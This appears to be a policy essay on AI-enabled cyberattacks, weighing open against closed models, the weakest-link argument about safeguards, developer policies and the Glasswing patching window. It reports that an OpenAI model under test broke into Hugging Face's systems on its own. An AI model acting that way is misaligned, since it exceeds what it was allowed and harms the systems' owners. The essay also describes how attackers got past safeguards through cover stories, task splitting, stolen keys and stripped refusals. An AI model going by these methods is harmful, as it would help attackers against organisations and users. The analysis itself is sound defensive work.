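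Exposure depends on where the model runs as well as on whether it is open.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | What the attacker can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model's own service | The developer | The account, the work in progress, and anonymity if the records identify them |
| Open model at a third-party host | The host, if it keeps logs | The same, but only if the host looks for misuse |
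| Open model on a rented machine | Normally nobody, though the cloud company has account and payment records | The machine, if someone complains or investigators ask |
| Open model on the attacker's own machine | Nobody else | Nothing, unless someone traces the attack or seizes the machine |

Running a model privately hides only the attacker's use of it. The victim can still notice a break-in, and investigators can still trace the servers and payments behind it. This privacy helps the attacker most during preparation, when the target has nothing to notice yet and the developer of a closed model may be the only outsider who could see what the attacker is doing.

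Companies access closed models through API keys, which work like passwords, and criminals steal them. Anthropic's 2026 report lists three things a thief gains: something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, because the requests appear to come from the key's owner. The attacker then pays almost nothing per run, and much of the exposure falls on the victim. However, the key's owner or the developer can cancel it at any time, and the attacker still has to get past the model's safeguards.

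Buying stolen or discounted access is also risky. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

### A novice, a criminal group and a state team

A novice with little money and no security training can't run the best open models at home. But a hosted open model is as easy to use as any chatbot, and it may answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. A closed model that costs $20 to access still has its safeguards, which the novice may not know how to get past. This weakens KIberblick's argument that the release of GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford the hardware could also have afforded $20 for a commercial model.

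For simple tasks, the hosted open model is therefore probably the novice's best choice. For difficult tasks, novices lose the most by using a weaker model because they can't fix its mistakes. This gives them the strongest reason to want a jailbreak, but they are also the least able to create one, so they depend on other people sharing jailbreaks that still work.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, according to Anthropic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist built their own tools and exploited a previously undocumented flaw, though with Claude's help, so they were probably not a novice.

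A criminal group cares more about volume. A thousand long runs would cost $85,000 at AISI's price for Opus, $46,000 for GLM-5.2 and $1,190 for V4-Pro. The group can afford a €10,000 computer and has someone who can set it up. If it runs a private model, no provider can ban it in the middle of an operation. For a group that attacks many poorly defended companies, a private open model looks like the better investment, with a closed model in reserve for harder targets.

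Some criminals pay even less by using stolen keys to AI services. Anthropic identified several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took AI keys from companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. No open model is cheaper to use than a stolen key, as long as attackers can keep getting new ones.

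A state team can pay for any of these routes. It could run Kimi K3 at full size in its own building, and it has engineers to modify the model and build the scaffolding. It also has the most to lose from a closed developer's logs, which could reveal its targets and methods to a foreign company and possibly to that company's government. In theory, a state would use a private open model except for tasks that only a closed model can do.

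In practice, states have kept using closed models. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude at every stage against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The best documented case is a Chinese group that did much the same a year earlier.

### Why did the spies use a closed model?

Open-weight models were already freely available in September 2025, when Anthropic caught the Chinese group using Claude. The group's choice is evidence against the idea that attackers will abandon closed models as soon as they can run open ones.

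Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second.

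Anthropic eventually detected the group through that sustained activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations. The report doesn't explain why the group chose a closed model, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

Capability is a plausible reason the group didn't use an open model. Open models were then 6 to 10 months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, and in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published a month earlier, none had got through a simulated network without hints. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, publicly available security tools, so it didn't need brilliant exploits, but it did need a model that could keep a long job going with little supervision. Open models have lagged most on long jobs.

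If state groups used closed models only because they were more capable, they should have begun to leave once open models caught up. It is too early to tell whether they are leaving. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 got as far on AISI's simulated network as Opus 4.5, which didn't exist at the time of the 2025 campaign. But Anthropic's later report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so most of its cases predate GLM-5.2, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights only on 28 August. In October, Barry still put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber.

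The later cases suggest that attackers don't always want the most capable model. They used Anthropic's Sonnet, Opus and Haiku models, including Haiku even though it is the smallest line. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with the stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it credits partly to their safeguards. Attackers may have tried those models and failed, or found that the weaker ones were good enough. At least one criminal group wanted a stronger model and tried over a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked.

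Convenience probably explains much of the rest. A closed model comes with fast servers, regular improvements and an agent that works immediately. In 2025, a cover story was enough to get past the safeguards. Sanabria's rule of thumb is that attackers won't do extra work unless forced to, and setting up a private model of comparable quality would have added work for little obvious gain.

Habit is the hardest explanation to test. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Those attackers may have already used it for ordinary programming, or they may have compared the alternatives and preferred it. Their behavior after the ban would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who used Claude out of habit might open another account, while someone who used it for convenience might switch once bans became a nuisance. However,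 Anthropic can't see whether they switched to a model on a private machine.

The same blind spot affects all the evidence. Developers of closed models can find and report misuse of them, but when someone runs an open model privately, no provider can see what they do with it. Attackers also seem to be trying open models. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though "open-source" may describe the agent software and not the model it uses.

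Capability is therefore the most likely reason the group chose Claude in 2025, and convenience has probably become more important since. Exposure may also have mattered less to the group than one would infer from its logs. A state team working from its own country is unlikely to face arrest. When this one was detected, it lost some accounts, the secrecy of its methods and, for a while, its access to Claude. It had already broken into several organisations, and there is some evidence that it had passed that access on to other teams. If developers could stop such an operation within an hour, before the first break-in, a state would have a much better reason to run its own model.

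## The argument that closed-model safeguards are futile

The spies and criminals in Anthropic's reports kept using a closed model when they could have run an open one. If open models become good enough to replace it, developers of closed models may wonder why they should keep refusing requests, filtering content and banning users. The weakest-link argument is that they needn't, because closed-model safeguards prevent no harm once an equally capable model without them is freely available. This is true for some tasks, but the argument applies much less widely than it seems to.

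### Chains and city walls

The idea comes from economics. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied public goods, which benefit everyone in a group no matter who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that a group gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer pointed out that for some goods it gets only the smallest contribution, as when each member is responsible for one link of a chain. A correction he published two years later, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), gives the formula, in which *xᵢ* is the contribution of member *i* and *X* is what the whole group gets:

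**X = min xᵢ**

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied this to computer security. He gave the example of a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point does.

Safeguards on AI models resemble the wall in one respect. An attacker who gets a refusal from five models and an answer from the sixth has the answer. But a low point in a wall lets in any army, while an unprotected model is useful only to attackers whose task it can do. Small open models without safeguards have been around for years, and they haven't made it pointless to protect models that can build browser exploits. Attackers want the most capable model they can reach, so the minimum has to leave out models that aren't up to the task:

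**protection for a task = the weakest safeguards on any model that can do it**

Suppose there are four models. An old open model has an ability of 20 and the best open model has 70, and neither has any safeguards left. One closed model has an ability of 80 and blocks half of all attackers. The other has an ability of 95 and blocks 90% of them.

| Difficulty of the task | Models that can do it | Protection |
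|---|---|---|
| 60 | Best open model, both closed models | 0% |
| 75 | Both closed models | 50% |
| 90 | Strongest closed model | 90% |

Hirshleifer's original rule would put protection at zero for all three tasks.

He also described in-between goods, for which small contributions matter more than large ones but large ones still matter. These may fit misuse better, since some attackers never find the least protected model. If a fifth of attackers try only the strongest closed model and the rest go straight to the open one, protection for the easiest task is 0.2 × 90%, or 18%.

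### The premises, and who holds them

The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers use the least protected model that is adequate for their task.
2. An open-weight model is adequate for the task.
3. Its safeguards come off cheaply.
4. A closed model would add nothing for that task.

If all four are true, an attacker loses nothing when a closed model refuses a task, so the model's safeguards prevent no harm from that task.

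SecureBio comes close to making this argument about biology. It found the strongest safeguards in a few closed models, but wrote that even these "offer little practical security" if highly capable, permissive open models are freely available. This worried SecureBio because it estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead of open ones. But it doesn't conclude that developers should give up on safeguards, and hopes they will use its results to find and fix the gaps.

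Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, likewise acknowledges that some of the company's own precautions would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

*The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) draws the milder conclusion that people who see AI's biological risks mainly as a matter of access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should give open weights at least as much attention. That could be good advice even if closed-model safeguards prevent a lot of harm.

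### Where blocked attackers go

Real attacks seem to contradict the claim that attackers use the least protected model that can do the job, since spies and criminals have kept using convenient closed services. A defender of the argument can reply that they had little reason to switch, because a patient attacker could get past Claude's safeguards with a cover story. The argument depends on which models attackers would use if the safeguards did stop them.

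Some attackers blocked by a closed model would probably give up rather than switch to an open one. Williams and colleagues doubted that attackers would always know of a suitable alternative and be able to switch to it easily. Suppose a closed model's safeguards block 1,000 would-be attackers in a year, and 700 of them move to an open model that serves them just as well. The safeguards have still stopped the other 300, and would be futile only if all 1,000 had moved.

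Those 300 are probably the least skilled and least determined, so they may account for far less than 30% of the harm. Someone who spends months planning a mass-casualty attack has time to find another model. The premise is therefore stronger for the attackers people worry about most than for casual misusers.

### Adequate or equally good

An open model can be adequate for a task without being as good as a closed one. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, for example, but more slowly than Mythos 5. If safeguards force a criminal gang to use the slower model, the gang may still commit its crimes but reach fewer victims.

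Speed matters less to an attacker who needs a single exploit and has a month to build it. For that attacker, the open-weight and closed models may be equally useful in practice, and the argument that closed-model safeguards are futile holds.

Attackers can also do more by combining a closed model with an open one than by using the open one alone, as Jones and colleagues found. This finding is a reason to monitor accounts, but it is a weak argument for refusals and filters.

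### How cheaply the safeguards come off

The evidence is strongest for the premise about removing an open model's safeguards. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, but hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Biology could become an exception if keeping dangerous material out of the training data has a lasting effect, but studies so far have reached conflicting results.

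Kim sees promise in another change to early training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on more documents about well-behaved AI, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Part of the effect survived later training. But the experiment measured the model's own behaviour, not whether it would help an attacker, and ordinary later training is a much weaker test than a deliberate attempt to undo the effect.

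### One task and one date at a time

All four premises can be true of one task and false of another, so the argument has to be made separately for each task. The table applies it to five tasks as of December 2026.

| Task | Is an open model adequate? | What would a jailbroken closed model add? | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a phishing email | Yes | Nothing, since closed models will write it without a jailbreak | Yes |
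| Explaining biology to a novice | Probably | At most slightly better answers | Mostly |
| Building a complete exploit | Sometimes | Speed and reliability | Only for patient attackers |
| Taking over a better-protected network | No published success | Nearly everything | No |
| Stealing customer records through a company's AI agent | No | Access to the records, if the attack is on the agent itself | No |

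Whether the argument holds can change quickly. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, which greatly strengthened the argument that safeguards against exploit-building are futile. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Nobody has shown that an open model can do this, so the release of GLM-5.3 was no reason to leave Astra without safeguards.

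Epoch AI reported in October that open-weight models lag closed models by six to seven months in cyber. At that lag, safeguards on a new hacking ability would be useful for about half a year before open-weight models matched it. By then, closed models will probably have other new abilities to safeguard, and this will continue as long as they stay ahead.

A developer can also misapply the argument by extending it from one task to a whole model. Suppose the developer removed all safeguards from the closed model with an ability of 80 because an open model could do tasks of difficulty 60. Protection for tasks of difficulty 75 would fall from 50% to zero, although no open model could do them. The argument can justify removing a filter on one kind of request, but it justifies removing all of a model's safeguards only if open models match that model at every dangerous task.

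### What open models may learn from closed ones

The argument also assumes that open models would be just as capable whatever closed developers did. That may be false because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. If open models are distilled from closed ones, safeguards on the closed models limit what the open ones can learn.

In the most prominent dispute, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computer systems, so Claude's answers would contain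 few good examples of that work. A model trained on them could pick up Claude's general skills without learning to build exploits.

K3's scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit the simpler one that Moonshot hadn't trained the model much on hacking. In support of the first explanation, The Decoder notes that UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This makes it less likely that Moonshot could have copied those abilities, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot copied anything else.

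The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, it was available for less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3, although Moonshot could have used other Claude models for longer. Researchers could test K3 on dangerous biology, which Anthropic also filters. If K3 were unusually weak there too, the distillation explanation would be more plausible.

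GLM's progress suggests that filters can't keep hacking skills out of open models for long. GLM-5.3, which was not part of Kratsios's accusation, roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after Z.AI trained it on cyber tasks. If that training explains its skill, a developer can teach a model to hack without copying a closed model's answers.

Exploits suit this kind of training because a computer can check whether they work. It can't check most laboratory advice this way, so filters on closed models may do more to slow the spread of dangerous biological knowledge than of hacking skills.

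In October 2024, Anthropic noted in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risks, that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. If distillation does pose a safety problem, a closed developer that dropped its filters because open models had caught up would give the developers of open models better training material. The next open models could be more dangerous as a result.

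### What the developers' own policies allow

The three leading closed developers have each made some allowance for competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI does so in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind and Anthropic do so in the policies already mentioned.

| Developer | Wording | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that adjusting won't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than that developer |
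| Anthropic, July 2026 | It may take into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | If industry-wide risk is high, it must compare itself with competitors and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in going ahead, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | If similar models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | It must weigh this along with other factors, such as how well its own protections work |

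OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits, but it drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The clause may soon change, because OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Google DeepMind's clause leaves the most to the company's discretion, with no requirement to announce an adjustment or stay ahead of the competitor. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticises the whole policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

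Anthropic's policy requires the company to admit when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This makes it harder to obscure a large total risk by pointing out that one model adds little to it.

### The ratchet

Such clauses can reinforce each other. One company relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, and its new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next company. If every release raises the total risk by 5%, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 12 releases the total will have risen by about 80%.

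Özcan and colleagues see a problem of this kind in OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing ones, but they call that comparison a moving target and note that it had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models without presenting comparable tests. Anyone comparing a new model with those already available can now include all three in the comparison.

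OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would prevent it from having the weakest safeguards. But OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a great deal if the competitor had published an open model with almost none, because nearly any filter would be more protective than that.

Varian's analysis helps explain why developers might weaken their safeguards. If only the weakest protection counts, nobody has a reason to do more than whoever cares least, because the extra effort is wasted. Varian also shows that courts could give everyone a reason to meet a standard of care by making anyone who falls below it pay for the resulting damage.

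Several developers and critics want common rules of some kind. Özcan and colleagues call for shared standards for open releases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by developers with government intervention. Common rules would have to cover open-weight developers too, and requiring filters or monitoring would do little about copies that people run privately.

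Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans for Anthropic itself and more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If one company paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

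This is weakest-link reasoning about the whole industry, and other companies can use it just as easily. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Still, a company can drop a promise to pause without weakening its existing safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

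Developers can also copy each other's stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy commits it to try hard to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and no more costly to adopt. In a post explaining the February change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies had since built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own influence, and competitors might have done some of this anyway. But if protection depends on the least careful of the capable developers, a careful developer may help most by persuading others to copy a safeguard.

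Closed-model developers' recent behaviour doesn't show a general weakening of safeguards. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra even though GLM-5.3 had just come out. SecureBio saw closed models' caution about biology both increase and decrease, and it didn't link any of these changes to open models.

### What safeguards do besides blocking

Even if safeguards fail to block a harmful request, they can help the developer catch the person who made it. OpenAI's framework treats monitoring as a safeguard because it can allow the company to stop a user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Anthropic's 2024 plan for its stricter safeguards describes a way to monitor cheaply, in which a small model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The company then uses what it learns to update its real-time filters.

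Monitoring also gives developers evidence about attackers, as in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. But strict blocking may drive attackers to models that no one can monitor, so a developer might learn more by letting a suspicious but low-risk conversation continue for a while.

Refusals may also put off people acting on impulse who won't look for another model, but the evidence for this is thin. Safeguards seem to have deterred few of the novices who used early-2025 models for biology tasks on computers, though today's stricter models may deter more.

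Perhaps the best reason to keep safeguards that seem futile today is that the next model may need them. Anthropic was still building its new safeguards when it published its plan in October 2024, and it first switched them on seven months later, in May 2025. That is longer than most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. If a developer dismantled its filters whenever open models caught up and rebuilt them for each new ability, the new filters could easily come too late. Keeping the filters running, even on requests that matter less, gives the developer practice at finding jailbreaks and telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

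Developers can also misjudge what their models can do. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing because it had underestimated the model's abilities. That model was acting on its own in a test, but a company could also underestimate a model and wrongly decide that it adds nothing to what open models can do.

Most of these benefits shrink as attackers switch to open models, but the benefit of being ready for the next closed model does not, because it depends on what closed models will be able to do rather than on who still misuses the current ones.

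### What safeguards cost legitimate users

The burden of these safeguards falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Filters can block harmless work, as with Fable 5, and monitoring can mean storing customers' data. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI introduced it mainly to catch dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, but the example shows that close monitoring can be expensive.

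In biology, SecureBio found that the few mistaken refusals cluster around questions close to dangerous topics. Most students and doctors will rarely encounter them, but scientists who study dangerous viruses or plan for outbreaks may encounter them often.

The weakest-link argument makes these drawbacks harder to justify. Suppose a filter turns away 100 attackers and blocks 10,000 harmless requests, or 100 for every attacker. If 90 of those attackers get equally good help from an open model, the filter has kept help from only ten, and it has blocked 1,000 harmless requests for each of them. That might be justified to prevent a mass-casualty attack, but probably not to prevent a slightly better phishing email.

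Blocking can also hurt defenders, since much of their work looks like an attacker's. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. In an emergency, a security team can benefit from an open model's permissiveness as much as a criminal does.

Developers have a reasonable case for blocking less and relying more on monitoring where open models are already as good as closed ones. If closed models are still ahead, developers can keep the filters and exempt people they have vetted. Anthropic's 2024 plan proposed judging applicants for such exemptions on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their work is. This suits a hospital's security team or an established laboratory. A student or independent researcher may find it harder to qualify and, like an attacker, may end up using an open model because the closed one blocks their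 requests.

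## What the lag gives defenders time to do

A safeguard that will be futile in six months can still protect people until then, and defenders may be able to use the time to make the attack harder. AISI calls this preparation time. The preparation window opens when defenders first get a capability through a closed model and closes when that capability is available without safeguards, normally because someone has published the weights of an equally capable open model.

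### Two conditions

The lag helps only if the closed model's capability is hard to misuse in the meantime and defenders use the time. If a reliable jailbreak is circulating on the day the closed model comes out, attackers get the capability at the same time as defenders. If defenders do nothing, attackers find the same unfixed weaknesses a few months later, when an open-weight model catches up.

Defenders can benefit from the window even if their fix isn't ready when it closes. Suppose they find a flaw on day *d* and need *F* days to develop a fix and get it to users, while attackers get the capability on day *W*. Users are then exposed for *d* + *F* − *W* days, or not at all if that number is negative. This table assumes a window of 150 days.

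| Time needed to protect users | Exposure if found on day 10 | Exposure if found on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | None |
| 60 days | None | 10 days |
| 365 days | 225 days | 315 days |

The defence that takes a year is late in both cases, but without the window users would have been exposed for 150 days longer.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. The first 50 or so partners maintain software that much of the internet relies on. In a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explains that it held the model back because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

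By then, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic later counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

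The first condition seems to have held fairly well, though not perfectly. Outsiders gained access to the restricted model in April, and the public could use Fable 5 from June, so protection then depended on that model's filters. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models up to August.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

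The weights came out on 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began. A month later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start, but that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

The extra two weeks gave a maintainer with no other work enough time to fix one more serious flaw, based on Anthropic's finding that such flaws take two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers, however, had long backlogs. Z.AI was also already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its own service, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, so defenders had no extra time after 14 August against anyone who could get past the service's safeguards.

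### How many flaws did developers fix in time?

Nobody has published the number of Glasswing flaws that developers had fixed by 28 August. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme, in which Anthropic reports flaws to the software's maintainers.

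For that part, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a figure from almost the right date, 421 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard in early September. The number probably dates from 26 August, because Garrity also quotes a 91.4% share of valid findings, which matches the review figures for that day in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The May figures below come from a message on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

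| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 26 August | About 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

That share is approximate because the August total for reported flaws comes from a separate ledger. Still, by 26 August the industry's usual 90-day deadline for fixing a reported flaw had passed for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them.

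Maintainers fixed about 3.4 flaws a day between May and August and 3.1 a day between August and November, while the number of reports more than doubled. At the later rate, the flaws still open in November would take about four years to fix. Some of them will be false alarms that don't need fixing, though, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. KIberblick attributes the difference to VulnCheck's use of the ledger's "fixed" label, whereas the dashboard counts every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard's number is the better measure of fixes, but Anthropic warns that a fix's release doesn't mean users have widely installed it. The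 number of flaws that were harmless in practice by 28 August must therefore be lower than 421.

Human work is the bottleneck, because someone has to reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is, write a report, and then write and test a fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The reports can also waste their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but these ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger.

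In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) had already complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic's answer on the details is reasonable, since publishing them before users have updated would help attackers, but withholding them means outsiders can't check most of the 129,000.

Companies that fix their own code probably did better than the open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. The lag may therefore have helped large software companies a lot, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were probably still unpatched when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

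### When a published fix helps the attacker

A fix protects only the people who have installed it, and before they do, it can show attackers where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users. It describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but a skilled reader can often recognise them. Security researchers use the term "patch gap" for the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

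In October 2026, Ament and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had used this gap to break into six Firefox versions for about $1,000 each. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when the version came out. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, and it then worked without help. It had to produce a web page that would take a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

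The $1,000 covers only the computing for each attack. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total, including on preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so an attacker starting from nothing might pay well over $1,000 for the first success. No provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.AI's. They had described the work as a security exercise, and a criminal could make the same claim.

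Firefox users were slightly less exposed than these results suggest. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. Attempts on Chrome failed, though the researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models.

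A closed model had done similar work months earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight from 21 Windows patches without the source code, so keeping code private may not protect a company for long.

Suppose a developer publishes a fix on Monday and ships it the following Monday. An attacker who needs two days to turn the fix into a working exploit has one by Wednesday, so every user is exposed for at least five days, plus however long they take to update. A programme like Glasswing produces many more fixes, and each one creates the same kind of gap. If fixes don't reach users faster as discovery speeds up, users could be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaws.

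Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, to move them from test versions to users faster, and to avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which the researchers think may still be too slow. Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This would press slow developers to move faster, but it won't give overloaded volunteers more time.

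### Lambert's second thoughts

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but that this would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new kind of danger. His evidence was the lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable.

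Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" affected the software platform GitLab, among others. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stands by it, but is "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for what he now expects to be an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability.

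The public evidence doesn't establish how much open models contributed to October's events. The timing is consistent with a contribution, since GLM-5.3's weights had been out for about eight weeks. But disclosures usually come from people trying to get a flaw fixed, and they could have used a closed model, an open one or neither. Glasswing's known share is also small. VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 of the 93,450 flaws publicly catalogued in 2026, and knew of attackers exploiting just two of them.

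Lambert's original argument had a weakness even before October. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release doesn't show that an April release would have been harmless, because large companies had used the 143 days in between to fix flaws. He does make a good point that attackers still have work to do once they have an exploit. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have needed victims and a way to profit from their files.

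### Defenders use open models too

Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence. The clearest example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital needs longer.

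Both could be right about the defenders they have in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who work with open models every day and can use one in an emergency. A hospital may run old equipment that it can't switch off to update, and a better model doesn't change that. Delangue's argument works best if a few skilled teams build defences that everyone else receives automatically, as with browser updates.

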